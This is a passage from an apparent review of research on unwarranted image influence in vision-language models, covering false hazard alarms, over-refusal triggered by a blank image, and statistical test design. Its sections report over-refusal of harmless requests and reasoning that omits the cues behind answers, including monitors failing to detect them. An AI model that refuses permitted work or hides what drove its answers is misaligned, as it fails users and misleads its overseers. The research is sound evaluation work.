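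The false refusal rates also need caution, because two tables in the paper give different rates for what appears to be the same condition (red circles and matching wording on MSSBench). Qwen3-VL-8B's rate is 38.8% in one table and 16.4% in the other, and LLaVA-13B's is 94.0% in one and 32.8% in the other. With the lower rate, Qwen's d' would be 1.6 instead of 0.9, and the strongest condition would look like a real improvement in discrimination.

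The tables agree on the 60 SAVeS scenes, so the figures for those scenes are better for comparing the open models. Each cell gives refusals in unsafe scenes, then refusals in safe ones.

| Model | Prompt only | Circles | Circles and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% / 25% | 77% / 25% | 85% / 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78% / 22% | 90% / 27% | 88% / 32% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 33% / 62% | 65% / 85% | 43% / 72% |
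| LLaVA-13B | 57% / 60% | 92% / 95% | 92% / 97% |
| LLaVA-34B | 23% / 10% | 42% / 12% | 43% / 15% |

LLaVA-13B has the highest refusal score in the last two columns because it refused almost everything. With circles and wording, it named the real hazard in only 18% of unsafe scenes. The circles may not be responsible, since in another of the paper's tests, without any circles, it refused 92% of unsafe scenes and 93% of safe ones. DeepSeek-VL refused safe scenes more often than unsafe ones in all three of these conditions.

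GPT-5, by contrast, was quick to raise an alarm on these scenes. With the prompt alone, it named the real hazard in 98% of unsafe scenes but refused half of the safe ones. Its c was about −1.0, compared with 0.5 on MSSBench, where it was reluctant to raise an alarm. One possible reason is that some scenes labelled safe contain hazards their designers overlooked. Hinojosa and colleagues did not test any models released in 2026.

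People could also misuse marks like these, either to draw attention away from a real danger or to make a model refuse safe requests.

### A worker far from the excavator

Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended not to condemn buildings, but it reported danger too often on construction sites. Zhou (2026) found this in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, using 355 pairs of edited photographs. Each pair showed the same worker in the same scene, once near an excavator and once farther away. The prompt asked whether the worker was close enough for the machine to strike.

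Qwen answered "hazard" for 85% of the near workers and 76% of the far ones, giving a d' of 0.3 and a c of −0.9. When Zhou removed the worker from the scene, the rate fell to 11%. Adding a worker at a harmless distance raised the rate by 65 percentage points, and moving that worker into danger added only 9 more. The model responded mostly to the presence of both a worker and an excavator, and much less to the distance between them.

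Distance in a photograph doesn't always match distance on the ground, so some of the nearer "far" workers might have been within reach of the machine. But this can't explain most of the false alarms. Qwen still flagged 66% of the most distant quarter of far workers, who stood at least 3.5 excavator-widths away (taking the square root of the machine's area in the picture as its width).

InternVL3.5-8B answered "hazard" for all 710 images, but its score for "hazard" was higher for the near image in 73% of pairs. The worker's position therefore affected the model, though not enough to change any answer.

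Zhou also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the worker was near or far. Given one near and one far image at random, the classifier for Qwen would rank them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen's own hazard scores. For InternVL, the figures were 91% and 63%. Zhou concludes that the models encode the distance but fail to use it in their decisions. Zhou also used the classifier to decide when to lower Qwen's hazard score. This raised the share of far workers that Qwen correctly cleared from 36% to 58%, without reducing the share of near workers it flagged.

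The conclusion is plausible for the edited pairs but doesn't clearly extend to ordinary photographs. On 140 unedited images, the classifier for Qwen ranked pairs correctly only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It may have learned something specific to pasted figures, or the real scenes, with several workers and varied camera angles, may have been too different from the edited ones. Qwen's own answers were no better on these images. It flagged 65 of the 70 scenes that broke the safety rule and 62 of the 70 that didn't. The safe scenes also contained a worker and an excavator, so a model couldn't do well by checking for the two objects. Qwen would look far more capable on a benchmark whose safe scenes often lack one of them.

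### Refusing harmless requests because of an image

Over-refusal is a false alarm in which a model declines a harmless request. Early tests, such as *MOSSBench* (2024), looked for pictures whose content makes models do this. An image with no content can also have this effect.

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones. None of the requests mentioned an image. The researchers compared refusals with and without a plain white picture attached. They tested five of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. The picture clearly changed the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7.

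With the blank picture, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking refused 89% of harmful requests instead of 71%, but it also refused 23% of harmless requests instead of 6%. Its d' fell slightly, from 2.12 to 1.98. A tester who had used only harmful requests would have concluded that the picture made the model safer. Refusals of harmless requests rose most in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 40% to 74%. d' fell in 8 of the 22 settings, rose in 3 and showed no clear change in the other 11.

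This influence is unwarranted, because a blank white image gives no reason to treat a request differently. It also doesn't depend much on what the picture shows, since an everyday photograph moved the criterion about as much as the blank image did in most settings. The researchers could compare the blank image with neutral text of the same length in 15 of the settings where the image had a clear effect. The text didn't reproduce the effect in 11 of them. In the other four, the longer input might be the cause.

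The two newest Qwen models in the study, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, showed no clear shift with the blank image, with or without reasoning. Muse-Glimmer-30B became slightly stricter. The researchers tested no closed models, and they can't yet explain why the same picture makes some models stricter and others more permissive.

Zhang and colleagues say their results refute an earlier conclusion that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". The results do show that the image matters, but the text still had the larger effect. Averaged over the 22 settings, harmful and harmless text differed by 1.74 standard deviations of evidence (the average d' without an image). The blank image moved the criterion by an average of 0.42.

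When a request has both harmless and harmful parts, even a well-placed criterion may be the wrong goal. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) argue in *DUAL-Bench* that a model should help with the harmless part and warn about the rest. In their tests with images, models usually refused outright or complied without enough care. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, answered in the preferred way only 12.9% of the time.

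## Whether models can say what influenced them

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. One of the web agents described earlier often clicked a product that never appeared in its reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't rely on reading the reasoning instead of running the same task with different images and comparing the results.

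### Comparing the reasoning with the answers

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested how often models name an influence by introducing cues into 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. A red box marked one object and a blue box marked the other. Each question had a bias-aligned version, in which the cue favoured the right answer, and a bias-opposed version, in which it favoured the wrong one. Cues in the text included a hint ("According to me, the answer is (A)"), asterisks around an option and the order of the options. Cues in the image were a printed hint, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions.

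The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the aligned versions minus its accuracy on the opposed ones. Where the gap was statistically significant, GPT-4.1 sorted the model's reasoning into three classes:

- **Relied:** the reasoning gives the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer.
- **Discarded:** the reasoning mentions the cue but treats it as irrelevant.
- **Unmentioned:** the reasoning never refers to the cue.

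An answer counts as influenced if the model got the aligned version right and the opposed version wrong. The articulation rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning falls in the "relied" class.

Some of those pairs will be due to chance, because models sometimes change their answers for no reason. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs flip toward the cue and 10 flip away from it, giving an accuracy gap of 20 points. If the 10 show how often chance flips an answer, then about 10 of the 30 are also due to chance. A model that named the cue in exactly the pairs where it mattered would have an articulation rate of only 67% (20 of 30). This ceiling is lower when the gap is smaller.

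The study covered 12 models from 2024 and 2025. Four of them (QVQ-72B, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. These four named the cues much more often than the other eight, which essentially never did. Two of the eight had been trained on written examples of reasoning, so that training alone isn't enough to make a model name the cues.

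Even the four models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. The researchers could not see the closed models' raw reasoning, so they used OpenAI's summaries for o4-mini and asked Gemini to write its reasoning in its answer. Some of the omissions may therefore come from the summaries.

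### Which cues models name

Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two sets of ordinary pictures. In Waterbirds, models decide whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and the background is sometimes misleading. In CelebA, they decide whether a celebrity is blond. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so a model might use a person's sex as a cue. The table gives results for six of the 12 models.

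| Model | Birds: accuracy, usual / unusual background | Named the background | Hair: accuracy, usual / unusual sex | Named the person's sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% / 64% | 76% | 91% / 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97% / 49% | 41% | 94% / 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% / 36% | 94% | 94% / 87% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% / 62% | 88% | 93% / 85% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 96% / 85% | 87% | 93% / 86% | 0% |
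| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 90% | 70% | 92% / 87% | 0% |

Models that had hardly ever mentioned a hint or a thicker box did mention the background, about as often as the reasoning models did. Whether a model mentions a cue therefore depends on the type of cue as well as the training. The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, as it does when using a bird's habitat to identify its type but not when using a person's sex to guess their hair colour.

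However, the hair results may not show a hidden influence. The photographs are not counterfactual pairs, and blond men may have shorter or darker hair than blond women, which would make the men harder to classify even for a model that ignored sex. The bird results may overstate how well models report what influenced them, because a model that cited the background in every answer would get a high articulation rate even if the background had rarely mattered.

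*Lie to Me* (2026), which tested newer open reasoning models with hints in text, also gives reason to doubt that reasonableness is the whole explanation. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that involved unethical information, but only 53.9% of those that appealed to someone's opinion. Using unethical information is hardly more reasonable than listening to an opinion. Models may acknowledge the hints involving unethical information more often because those hints stand out more.

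### Reading the reasoning without knowing the cue

An evaluator often doesn't know which cue to look for. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*. They gave models images of maths problems along with misleading text, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer was B. A second model, the monitor, then read the reasoning. In one condition, they told the monitor there might be a hint and asked whether it had influenced the answer. In the other, they asked only whether the answer relied mainly on text or on the image.

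For two Qwen2.5-VL models without special training in reasoning, the monitor did better when it wasn't told about the hint. Their short explanations seldom mentioned the hint but often contradicted the picture. For two Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, the monitor did better when it was told. These models mentioned the hint more often, but they also worked it into long, plausible accounts of the diagram, which the monitor mistook for visual reasoning when it wasn't told about the hint. A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, got similar scores when it wasn't told.

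Printing the hint on the image made little difference to its influence or to how easily the monitor detected it. This suggests that models don't mention box thickness mainly because it is subtle, rather than because it is visual. But Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models named a printed hint less often than the same kind of hint in text, so a hint's location may matter for some models.

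### Asking for a rule in advance

An evaluator could instead ask a model how it will decide, then check whether it decides that way. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tried this with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. The models stated, for example, what share of an object's pixels must be red before they would call it red. They also named the colours of partly coloured line drawings.

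GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a familiar colour. In one example, it set a threshold of 50% and noted that an apple was mostly white, but still called it red. When asked directly, it estimated the coloured area accurately, so misjudging the area doesn't explain the mistake. With equal amounts of colour, all five models broke their rules more often for familiar objects in their usual colours than for abstract shapes, so the objects' usual colours influenced the answers even though the rules didn't include them. The difference was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25–32 for the others.

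The paper's subtitle says that humans follow their rules and VLMs don't, but the human results are less clear. People who stated a rule before seeing the drawings gave an average threshold of 60%, yet they began calling objects coloured at about 33%. The researchers attribute this to people overestimating coloured areas, but the earlier work they cite found overestimates of only 10–20%, too little to make 33% look like 60%. People were more than 80% consistent only when the researchers replaced their stated thresholds with the ones they had actually used, an adjustment they didn't make for the models. The difference between people and models is clearer with familiar objects, which distorted the models' judgments but not people's.

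### Reasoning that reaches one answer and gives another

Sometimes a model's reasoning supports the right answer, but the model gives the wrong one. In an example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, a model described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then answered that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue opposed the right answer, so they could help an evaluator detect an influence that the reasoning doesn't mention. However, they were rarer with visual cues, where this help would be most useful.

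An answer that contradicts the model's reasoning can also be a good sign. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, started models' reasoning with a false statement about the image. Many open models still answered correctly, even though their reasoning ended with a different answer. The models that were least misled by the false statement were also the most likely to contradict their own reasoning, including on ordinary questions. Closed models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave answers that were more consistent with their reasoning.

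Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer, and they make clear that this is not the same as a true account of how the model decided. A thicker box, for example, could influence both the reasoning and the answer, and the two would agree even though the reasoning didn't mention the box. Reinforcement learning made their models more accurate but reduced this agreement. Rewarding agreement restored it, but combining that reward with training on misleading text made the training unstable.

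### Does reasoning remove the influence?

Reasoning could reduce an influence even when the model didn't mention it. In Ong's game, step-by-step reasoning removed most of the difference between the effects of kind and selfish pictures in Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral, the two open models that had shown one. In Shalankin's experiment, ratings still followed the printed numbers with reasoning, but another unwanted effect nearly disappeared. Changing the experimental set-up shifted one model's average rating of clean photographs by 0.70 points without reasoning and 0.03 with it.

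Reasoning made Pixtral less sensitive to the pictures in general. Without reasoning, its defection counts for the 30 kind images had a standard deviation of 24.8. With reasoning, this fell to 7.1, where chance alone would produce about 5.6. Qwen's fell from 13.0 to 8.0, where chance would produce about 7. Llama's barely changed, from 17.5 to 17.2, so the pictures continued to affect its choices.

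One possible reason that reasoning works for the game but not for the ratings is that a model's final answer mostly follows what it has written. The rules of the game are in the text, so a model can work through them without mentioning the picture. To rate a street, however, it has to describe the photograph, and the printed number may affect that description.

Several studies support the first part of this explanation. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) found that once a VLM has written down where one object is relative to another, it answers from that sentence instead of the image. Reasoning then helps mainly when the sentence is more accurate than the model's direct answer would have been. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) replaced the image partway through a model's reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% on questions about the new image when none of its earlier reasoning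 was kept, and 34.1% when all of it was. Asking in a new turn of the conversation raised the score to 85.4%. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) found that deleting the sentences that contained visual evidence reduced a model's tendency to keep its old answer more than deleting other text of the same length did.

However, models don't always follow what is in their reasoning. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) inserted answers into the reasoning of two models as they answered questions about text in images. The models gave the inserted answer at least 90% of the time when it was correct, but only 23% and 37% of the time when it was a wrong answer from the same image. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), by contrast, inserted false statements about images and concluded that models rely more on what they wrote than on the image.

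Some of the newest models seem better at returning to the image. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed a swapped image even when it contradicted what they had written, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their text. Extra reasoning may explain the difference, because Claude and GPT reasoned again before answering and the three that followed their text had reasoning switched off.

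Alternatively, the image may influence the answer before the reasoning begins. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tracked the probabilities of answers in 18 models and found that the eventual answer was often the most probable from the start or within the first few steps. Later steps usually made it more probable. A printed 8 could set the rating this early, and the analysis would then justify it. This explanation fits Shalankin's results but not Pixtral's, because reasoning substantially changed how often Pixtral defected.

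Ong's prompt also complicates the comparison, because its extra instructions, such as planning ahead, may have changed how the models approached the game. Pixtral's high defection rate, which left it little room to change, cannot fully explain why the gap shrank, because selfish images multiplied its odds of defecting by 1.6 without reasoning and by only 1.04 with it.

The data can't show whether the remedy worked because of the written reasoning or the extra instructions. To test the instructions, a researcher could ask only for step-by-step thinking. To test the written reasoning, the researcher could pair reasoning the model wrote for a kind picture with a selfish one. If the choice stayed the same, the picture would have no further influence once the reasoning was written. The same swap would work for photographs with different printed ratings.

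### Finding a printed number inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for an influence that the reasoning doesn't mention. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify something from one layer's activations. Shalankin trained probes on five open models to identify which of the six ratings was on a photograph. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. By layer 12, the probes were right at least 98% of the time in every model, and their best accuracy was at least 99.95%.

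A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether, or how much, the model uses it. A probe could identify the printed number from Gemma-4-E4B's activations 99.98% of the time, yet the number influenced this model's ratings the least of the five models. The best probes for each model were almost equally accurate, but the number explained anywhere from 18% to 63% of the variance in the ratings, depending on the model.

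Shalankin also trained probes to predict the rating that each model gave to the clean photograph. In four of the five models, these probes worked best in later layers than those where the number probes levelled off. The paper reports this pattern in all five, but its own figures give layer 34 for both points in Gemma-3-4b. Changing the printed number shows that the number causes the ratings to change. The paper describes its results as a causal account of anchoring, but the study didn't alter any activations, so it can't show which layers produce the change.

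### Is a correct answer overwritten?

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, looked for the point where a model goes wrong. Their picture, which Watanabe had posted online in 2018, shows a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. The researchers asked people and models which dot the line would hit, counting from the top and, separately, from the bottom.

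| Respondent | From the top (correct: 1) | From the bottom (correct: 11) |
|---|---|---|
| People (131) | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.0 | 2.5 |

The researchers conclude that the models share a human bias. But the correct dot is at the top, so a model can only err in one direction. The fifth dot from the top is the seventh from the bottom, yet Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered about 5 whichever end it counted from, and Claude about 4. These two models may just have tended to give a number near the middle of the range. Gemini's two answers did correspond to roughly the same dot.

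Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's vision encoder located the correct dot with an average error of 0.61 dots across 68 similar pictures. The researchers infer that the encoder represents the line accurately and that the mistake arises later. The encoder probably preserves the slope, but the probes had learned from correct answers to convert a slope into a dot number, which the language model may not be able to do. The test was also easy, because for each picture the probes had trained on three others with the same slope.

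The researchers then used a logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. They made Qwen begin its answer with "The line would hit the" and measured the probability of each digit coming next. The correct digit, 1, became the most likely around layers 35–45 of 64, with a probability of about 40–50%. By the last layer its probability had fallen to 4%, and 5 was the most likely at 29%. When the answer began with "The topmost dot is the", 1 remained the most likely through the last layer.

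This looks like a correct answer being overwritten, but the 1 may not have come from the line. It could be a default for any question about position, or the first digit of 10 or 11. Repeating the test with lines that lead to other dots would settle this. If the top answer in the middle layers changed to 3 for a line leading to the third dot and to 8 for one leading to the eighth, the model would have found the right answer before overwriting it.

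Asking Qwen to describe the slope before answering changed its average answer only from 5.45 to 5.10. With 20 runs per prompt, the true improvement could plausibly be as large as 1.2 dots, far short of the 4.45 dots needed. But this is a weak test of reasoning, because Qwen only had to give a visual impression, not calculate where the line would go.

To find out whether the late layers cause the mistake, researchers would have to change those layers' activations and check whether the answer changes. Huynh and colleagues did this kind of experiment when they blocked attention to irrelevant images, which corrected many of Qwen2.5-VL's errors. An intervention can also damage a model in unrelated ways, so it needs a control, such as a random change of the same size.

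Interventions can also reveal information that a logit lens misses. By cutting attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, *VLMs Read Aloud* found that the answer drew on text in the image from layer 14 onwards, but the words became readable under the logit lens only from layer 24.

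## What a test suite would contain and how to analyse it

A test suite can compare a model's decisions across images without access to its activations, so the same comparisons work on open and closed models. They also don't depend on the model's explanations of its decisions. The studies described so far supply most of the parts of such a suite, but none includes every part, and some used too few images to support a general conclusion.

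In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses a VLM to handle refund claims. The customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged, a clerk photographs the parcel on a coloured mat, and the model answers "approve" or "review". The suite would test whether the answer depends on the damage, as it should, and not on the colour of the mat.

### Image conditions

| Condition | In the refund example | What it measures |
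|---|---|---|
| No image | The written claim alone | How far the text settles the answer |
| Blank or noise image | A white or random picture of the same size | Compared with no image, the effect of attaching any picture |
| Unrelated image | A photo of a lake | Compared with a blank image, distraction by content |
| Opposed primes | An extra photo of someone returning a lost wallet, or of someone stealing one | Compared with each other, influence in a particular direction |
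| Single-feature edit | The same parcel on a red mat and on a green one | The influence of a cue |
| Same facts as text | A sentence describing the damage | The modality gap |
| Changed evidence | The same parcel with the damage edited out | Influence that the image ought to have |

The written task has to stay the same in every run. If the prompt introduces the picture, the tester also needs a run with the introduction but no picture, because merely mentioning a brain scan changed some models' diagnoses.

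The last row of the table is a positive control, a case where a working test must find an effect. Without one, a model that ignored every image would show no unwarranted influence and get a perfect score. The tester should set a pass mark in advance, such as a drop in approvals of at least 50 percentage points when the damage is removed.

For hazard judgments, SAVeS already supplies positive controls, because it pairs each instruction with a safe scene and an unsafe one. Both are needed because a model can refuse more often without identifying the hazard. In one test, Hinojosa and colleagues automatically placed a white circle over the relevant object and red circles over irrelevant ones. Qwen3-VL-8B then refused in 84% of unsafe scenes, up from 34%, but it also refused in 81% of safe scenes and never named the real hazard. However, the scoring counts an answer such as "I cannot see the object"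 as correct in safe scenes, so a model that detected nothing could pass that half of the test. A suite should count such answers separately.

Cropping can help explain a failure. Qwen3-VL-8B named the real hazard 10% of the time when it saw the full scene and 34% when it saw only the relevant part. Hiding the background instead raised the figure only to 13%, so the crop may have helped mainly by giving the object more of the model's visual tokens, rather than by removing distractions.

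### Tasks, and what existing benchmarks supply

A suite needs several kinds of task, because a model's result on one is a poor guide to its result on another.

To test decisions that need only text, the suite could reuse the factual questions and film reviews from Yoshida and colleagues, which already come with guiding, misleading, unrelated and noise images. Their emojis work well as opposing primes because they differ little except in expression. The prompt should require the model to name what it is judging, to avoid the doubt about Phi-3.5's answers.

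For choices between images, a suite could start with Cherep and colleagues' edited photographs, but it would need to separate edits to scenery from edits to facts and make one option better for the user.

Shalankin's street photographs can supply the rating task, with an irrelevant label such as "Bus 8" added.

For hazard judgments, a suite can reuse the paired scenes from SAVeS and MSSBench. SAVeS removed contradictory pairs from MSSBench by hand, and anyone reusing the original MSSBench should do the same. The analysis should report d' and c.

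Yu and colleagues have published the code for the page variants they used to test agents, but each task ends at the agent's first click on an item. A fuller test would continue to the purchase or booking and score the outcome, because small influences can accumulate. If an image adds a 3% chance of an error at each of ten independent steps, the chance of at least one such error is 26%.

### Checking the images and the set-up

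The suite should ask the model about the material in a separate conversation, so that the questions don't affect its decision. In the refund example, it would ask whether the parcel is damaged and what colour the mat is. The answers should be hard to guess. One of Pixtral's correct answers in Ong's reading check was "0", a common payoff in such games. An amount like $1.37 would have been harder to guess.

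Human raters who don't know the hypothesis should check that each prime conveys what the tester intended and that each edit leaves the relevant facts unchanged. Ong reports no such check on his images of kindness and selfishness. Raters could also score features such as brightness and the number of people, to show whether two sets of primes differ in anything besides their meaning.

Half the runs should reverse the order of the options or images, because repeating the same order cannot remove a preference for the first option. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment on this. Using part of a fixed budget to change the order, instead of using it all for repeats, raised GPT-4's agreement score from 60.9% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%.

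The suite also needs several wordings of each prompt. Didenko and colleagues found that a change in framing could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, although the models' ranking stayed much the same. The results for each wording should therefore appear beside the average.

Model version, system prompt, image size, reasoning setting and temperature should all match those of the product that the test is meant to inform. Setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise can increase the variance between questions. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of questions. At a temperature of zero, chances below one half become 0 and those above it become 1. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

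### Why the number of images matters more than the number of answers

Ong showed Pixtral 30 kind images and collected 200 answers for each, or 6,000 in all. Those answers contain much less information than 6,000 independent ones, because answers to the same image tend to be alike.

Pixtral defected in 63.2% of them. If every image had the same influence, the number of defections per image would vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of

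√(200 × 0.632 × 0.368) ≈ 6.8.

The actual standard deviation was 24.8. The ratio of the variances is (24.8 / 6.8)², or about 13.3, so the 6,000 answers give about as much information as 6,000 / 13.3 ≈ 450 independent ones.

Survey statisticians call this ratio the design effect. Didenko and colleagues give the standard formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where *n* is the number of answers per image and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same image. For Pixtral, ρ is only about 0.06, but with 200 answers per image even a weak correlation has a large effect. Collecting more answers would hardly help. An unlimited number for the same 30 images would be worth only about 490 independent answers, whereas 20 answers for each of 300 images would be worth about 2,800, for the same 6,000 calls to the model.

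Ignoring the clustering makes results look far too precise. Pixtral defected 10.1 percentage points more often with selfish images than with kind ones. Treating all the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.4 to 11.8 points, while treating each image as the unit of analysis gives about 4 to 16. Ong's significance test for these images correctly compares totals for each image. That comparison isn't possible in his colour experiment, because it has only one pair of tables.

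The same problem arises wherever questions come in groups. Miller found that allowing for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Psychologists call this mistake the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (2017), Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni found it throughout brain-imaging research, where researchers had treated results from a few pictures or words as if they applied to all similar ones. This inflated the test statistics by 50–200% in most of the datasets they reanalysed. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few pictures, which corresponds to many answers and few images here.

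A tester who cares only about a fixed set of images can ignore this variation. For example, a developer whose product displays one particular table needs results only for that table, but a general claim about "red cells" or "selfish images" requires a sample of them. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

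Didenko and colleagues cite a rough minimum of 50 clusters for the usual clustered standard errors. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against using the popular bootstrap method with fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and in his simulations most versions of it produced intervals that were too narrow.

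### One item from hypothesis to verdict

The retailer suspects that a red mat makes the model send more claims for review than a green one. Before testing this, it decides how large a shift would matter. It handles 10,000 claims a month and each needless review costs $4, so a shift of five percentage points would cost $2,000 a month. The retailer considers a smaller loss not worth fixing, so it sets the margin at five points in either direction. It could have chosen a tighter margin for wrongful approvals if those cost more.

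The retailer needs an equivalence test to show that the influence is smaller than the five-point margin. A nonsignificant result would not show this, because a test with too few photos can miss a large effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the shift is above −5 points, and the other tests whether it is below +5. Both are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

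If the true shift is zero, the number of photos needed for an 80% chance of success is approximately

N = ((1.645 + 1.282) × SD / margin)²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the shift from photo to photo. In a pilot it is 12.5 points, so N is 54. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

The retailer takes 60 photos of moderately damaged parcels and edits each into two versions, one with a red mat and one with a green mat. It collects 40 answers for each version, ten for each combination of two option orders and two wordings. The model describes the damage correctly in 58 of the 60 photos and always names the colour of the mat. Editing out the damage lowers the approval rate from 60% to 8%, which passes the positive control.

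The model sends 1.8 points more claims for review with the red mat. The standard error is 12.5 / √60, or 1.6 points, and the 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 4.5. The retailer can conclude that the mat has no important influence on the average claim. The table shows this outcome and three other possible ones.

| Photos | Average shift | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.8 | −0.9 to 4.5 | −1.4 to 5.0 | No important influence |
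| 60 | 3.0 | 0.3 to 5.7 | −0.2 to 6.2 | Undecided |
| 60 | 6.0 | 3.3 to 8.7 | 2.8 to 9.2 | Real influence, possibly important |
| 240 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.8 | 0.9 to 4.1 | Real influence, too small to matter |

The 95% interval shows whether the shift differs from zero, and the 90% interval shows whether it is small enough to ignore. The 3.0-point shift would not be significant in an ordinary significance test, so a careless reader might take the mat to be harmless. The last row shows the opposite risk, that a reader takes a trivial shift to be important because it is statistically significant. This risk grows with the number of trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about themselves, tested for equivalence because, with more than 11,000 trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant.

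The colour of the mat could still have large effects in opposite directions on different photos among the 60. The shift varies from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Chance in the answers alone would produce about 11, which leaves real differences between photos with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If these follow a bell curve, the colour of the mat shifts the review rate by more than five points in either direction for about 43% of photos. The retailer's average costs would hardly change, but some customers would get different treatment because of the mat. A retailer that cared about this would set a second limit in advance on the spread.

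Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same kind of cancellation when comparing two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Their scores on 1,000 maths questions differed by only 0.6 points. But 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse.

### Choosing the margin and the sample size

Singh also publishes tables of how many questions an equivalence test needs, but the numbers are too low because Singh uses 0.842 in the formula above instead of Lakens's 1.282. The larger value is correct when the true difference is zero, because the test can then fail on either side and the 20% risk of failure has to cover both. With Singh's numbers, the test has a 60% chance of success instead of the stated 80%. For the two versions of Qwen, using the larger value raises the number of questions needed at a margin of two points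 from 2,730 to about 3,780.

The choice of margin can change the conclusion. The 90% interval for Llama's response to kind and selfish images in Ong's game runs from about −3.5 to 4.0 points. His data would have supported the claim that the images made no important difference on average if the margin were five points, but would have been inconclusive if it were three.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) handled this by setting a margin of five points in advance and also reporting results for margins of three and seven. It justified five points by comparing them with the gaps of 30–48 points between groups of models. A margin based on costs, like the retailer's, is easier to defend, because an effect can be small compared with another effect and still do harm.

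If nobody set a margin beforehand, the researcher can report the smallest margin that the data would have met. For Llama, that is about 4.0 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds", because they rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are unimportant.

The formula also helps divide a budget between photos and answers. The retailer could have used 218 photos with eight answers per version, instead of 54 photos with 40. That would have covered four times as many parcels with about 3,500 answers instead of 4,320. But each extra photo also needs editing and checking by human raters, which may cost more than the answers.

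### Multilevel models

For the mat, the retailer could simply calculate the shift for each photo and average the results. A full suite has several scenarios, wordings and models, and a multilevel model can analyse them together. For the mat alone, it would look like this:

log-odds of "review" = β₀ + β₁x + sⱼ + tⱼx.

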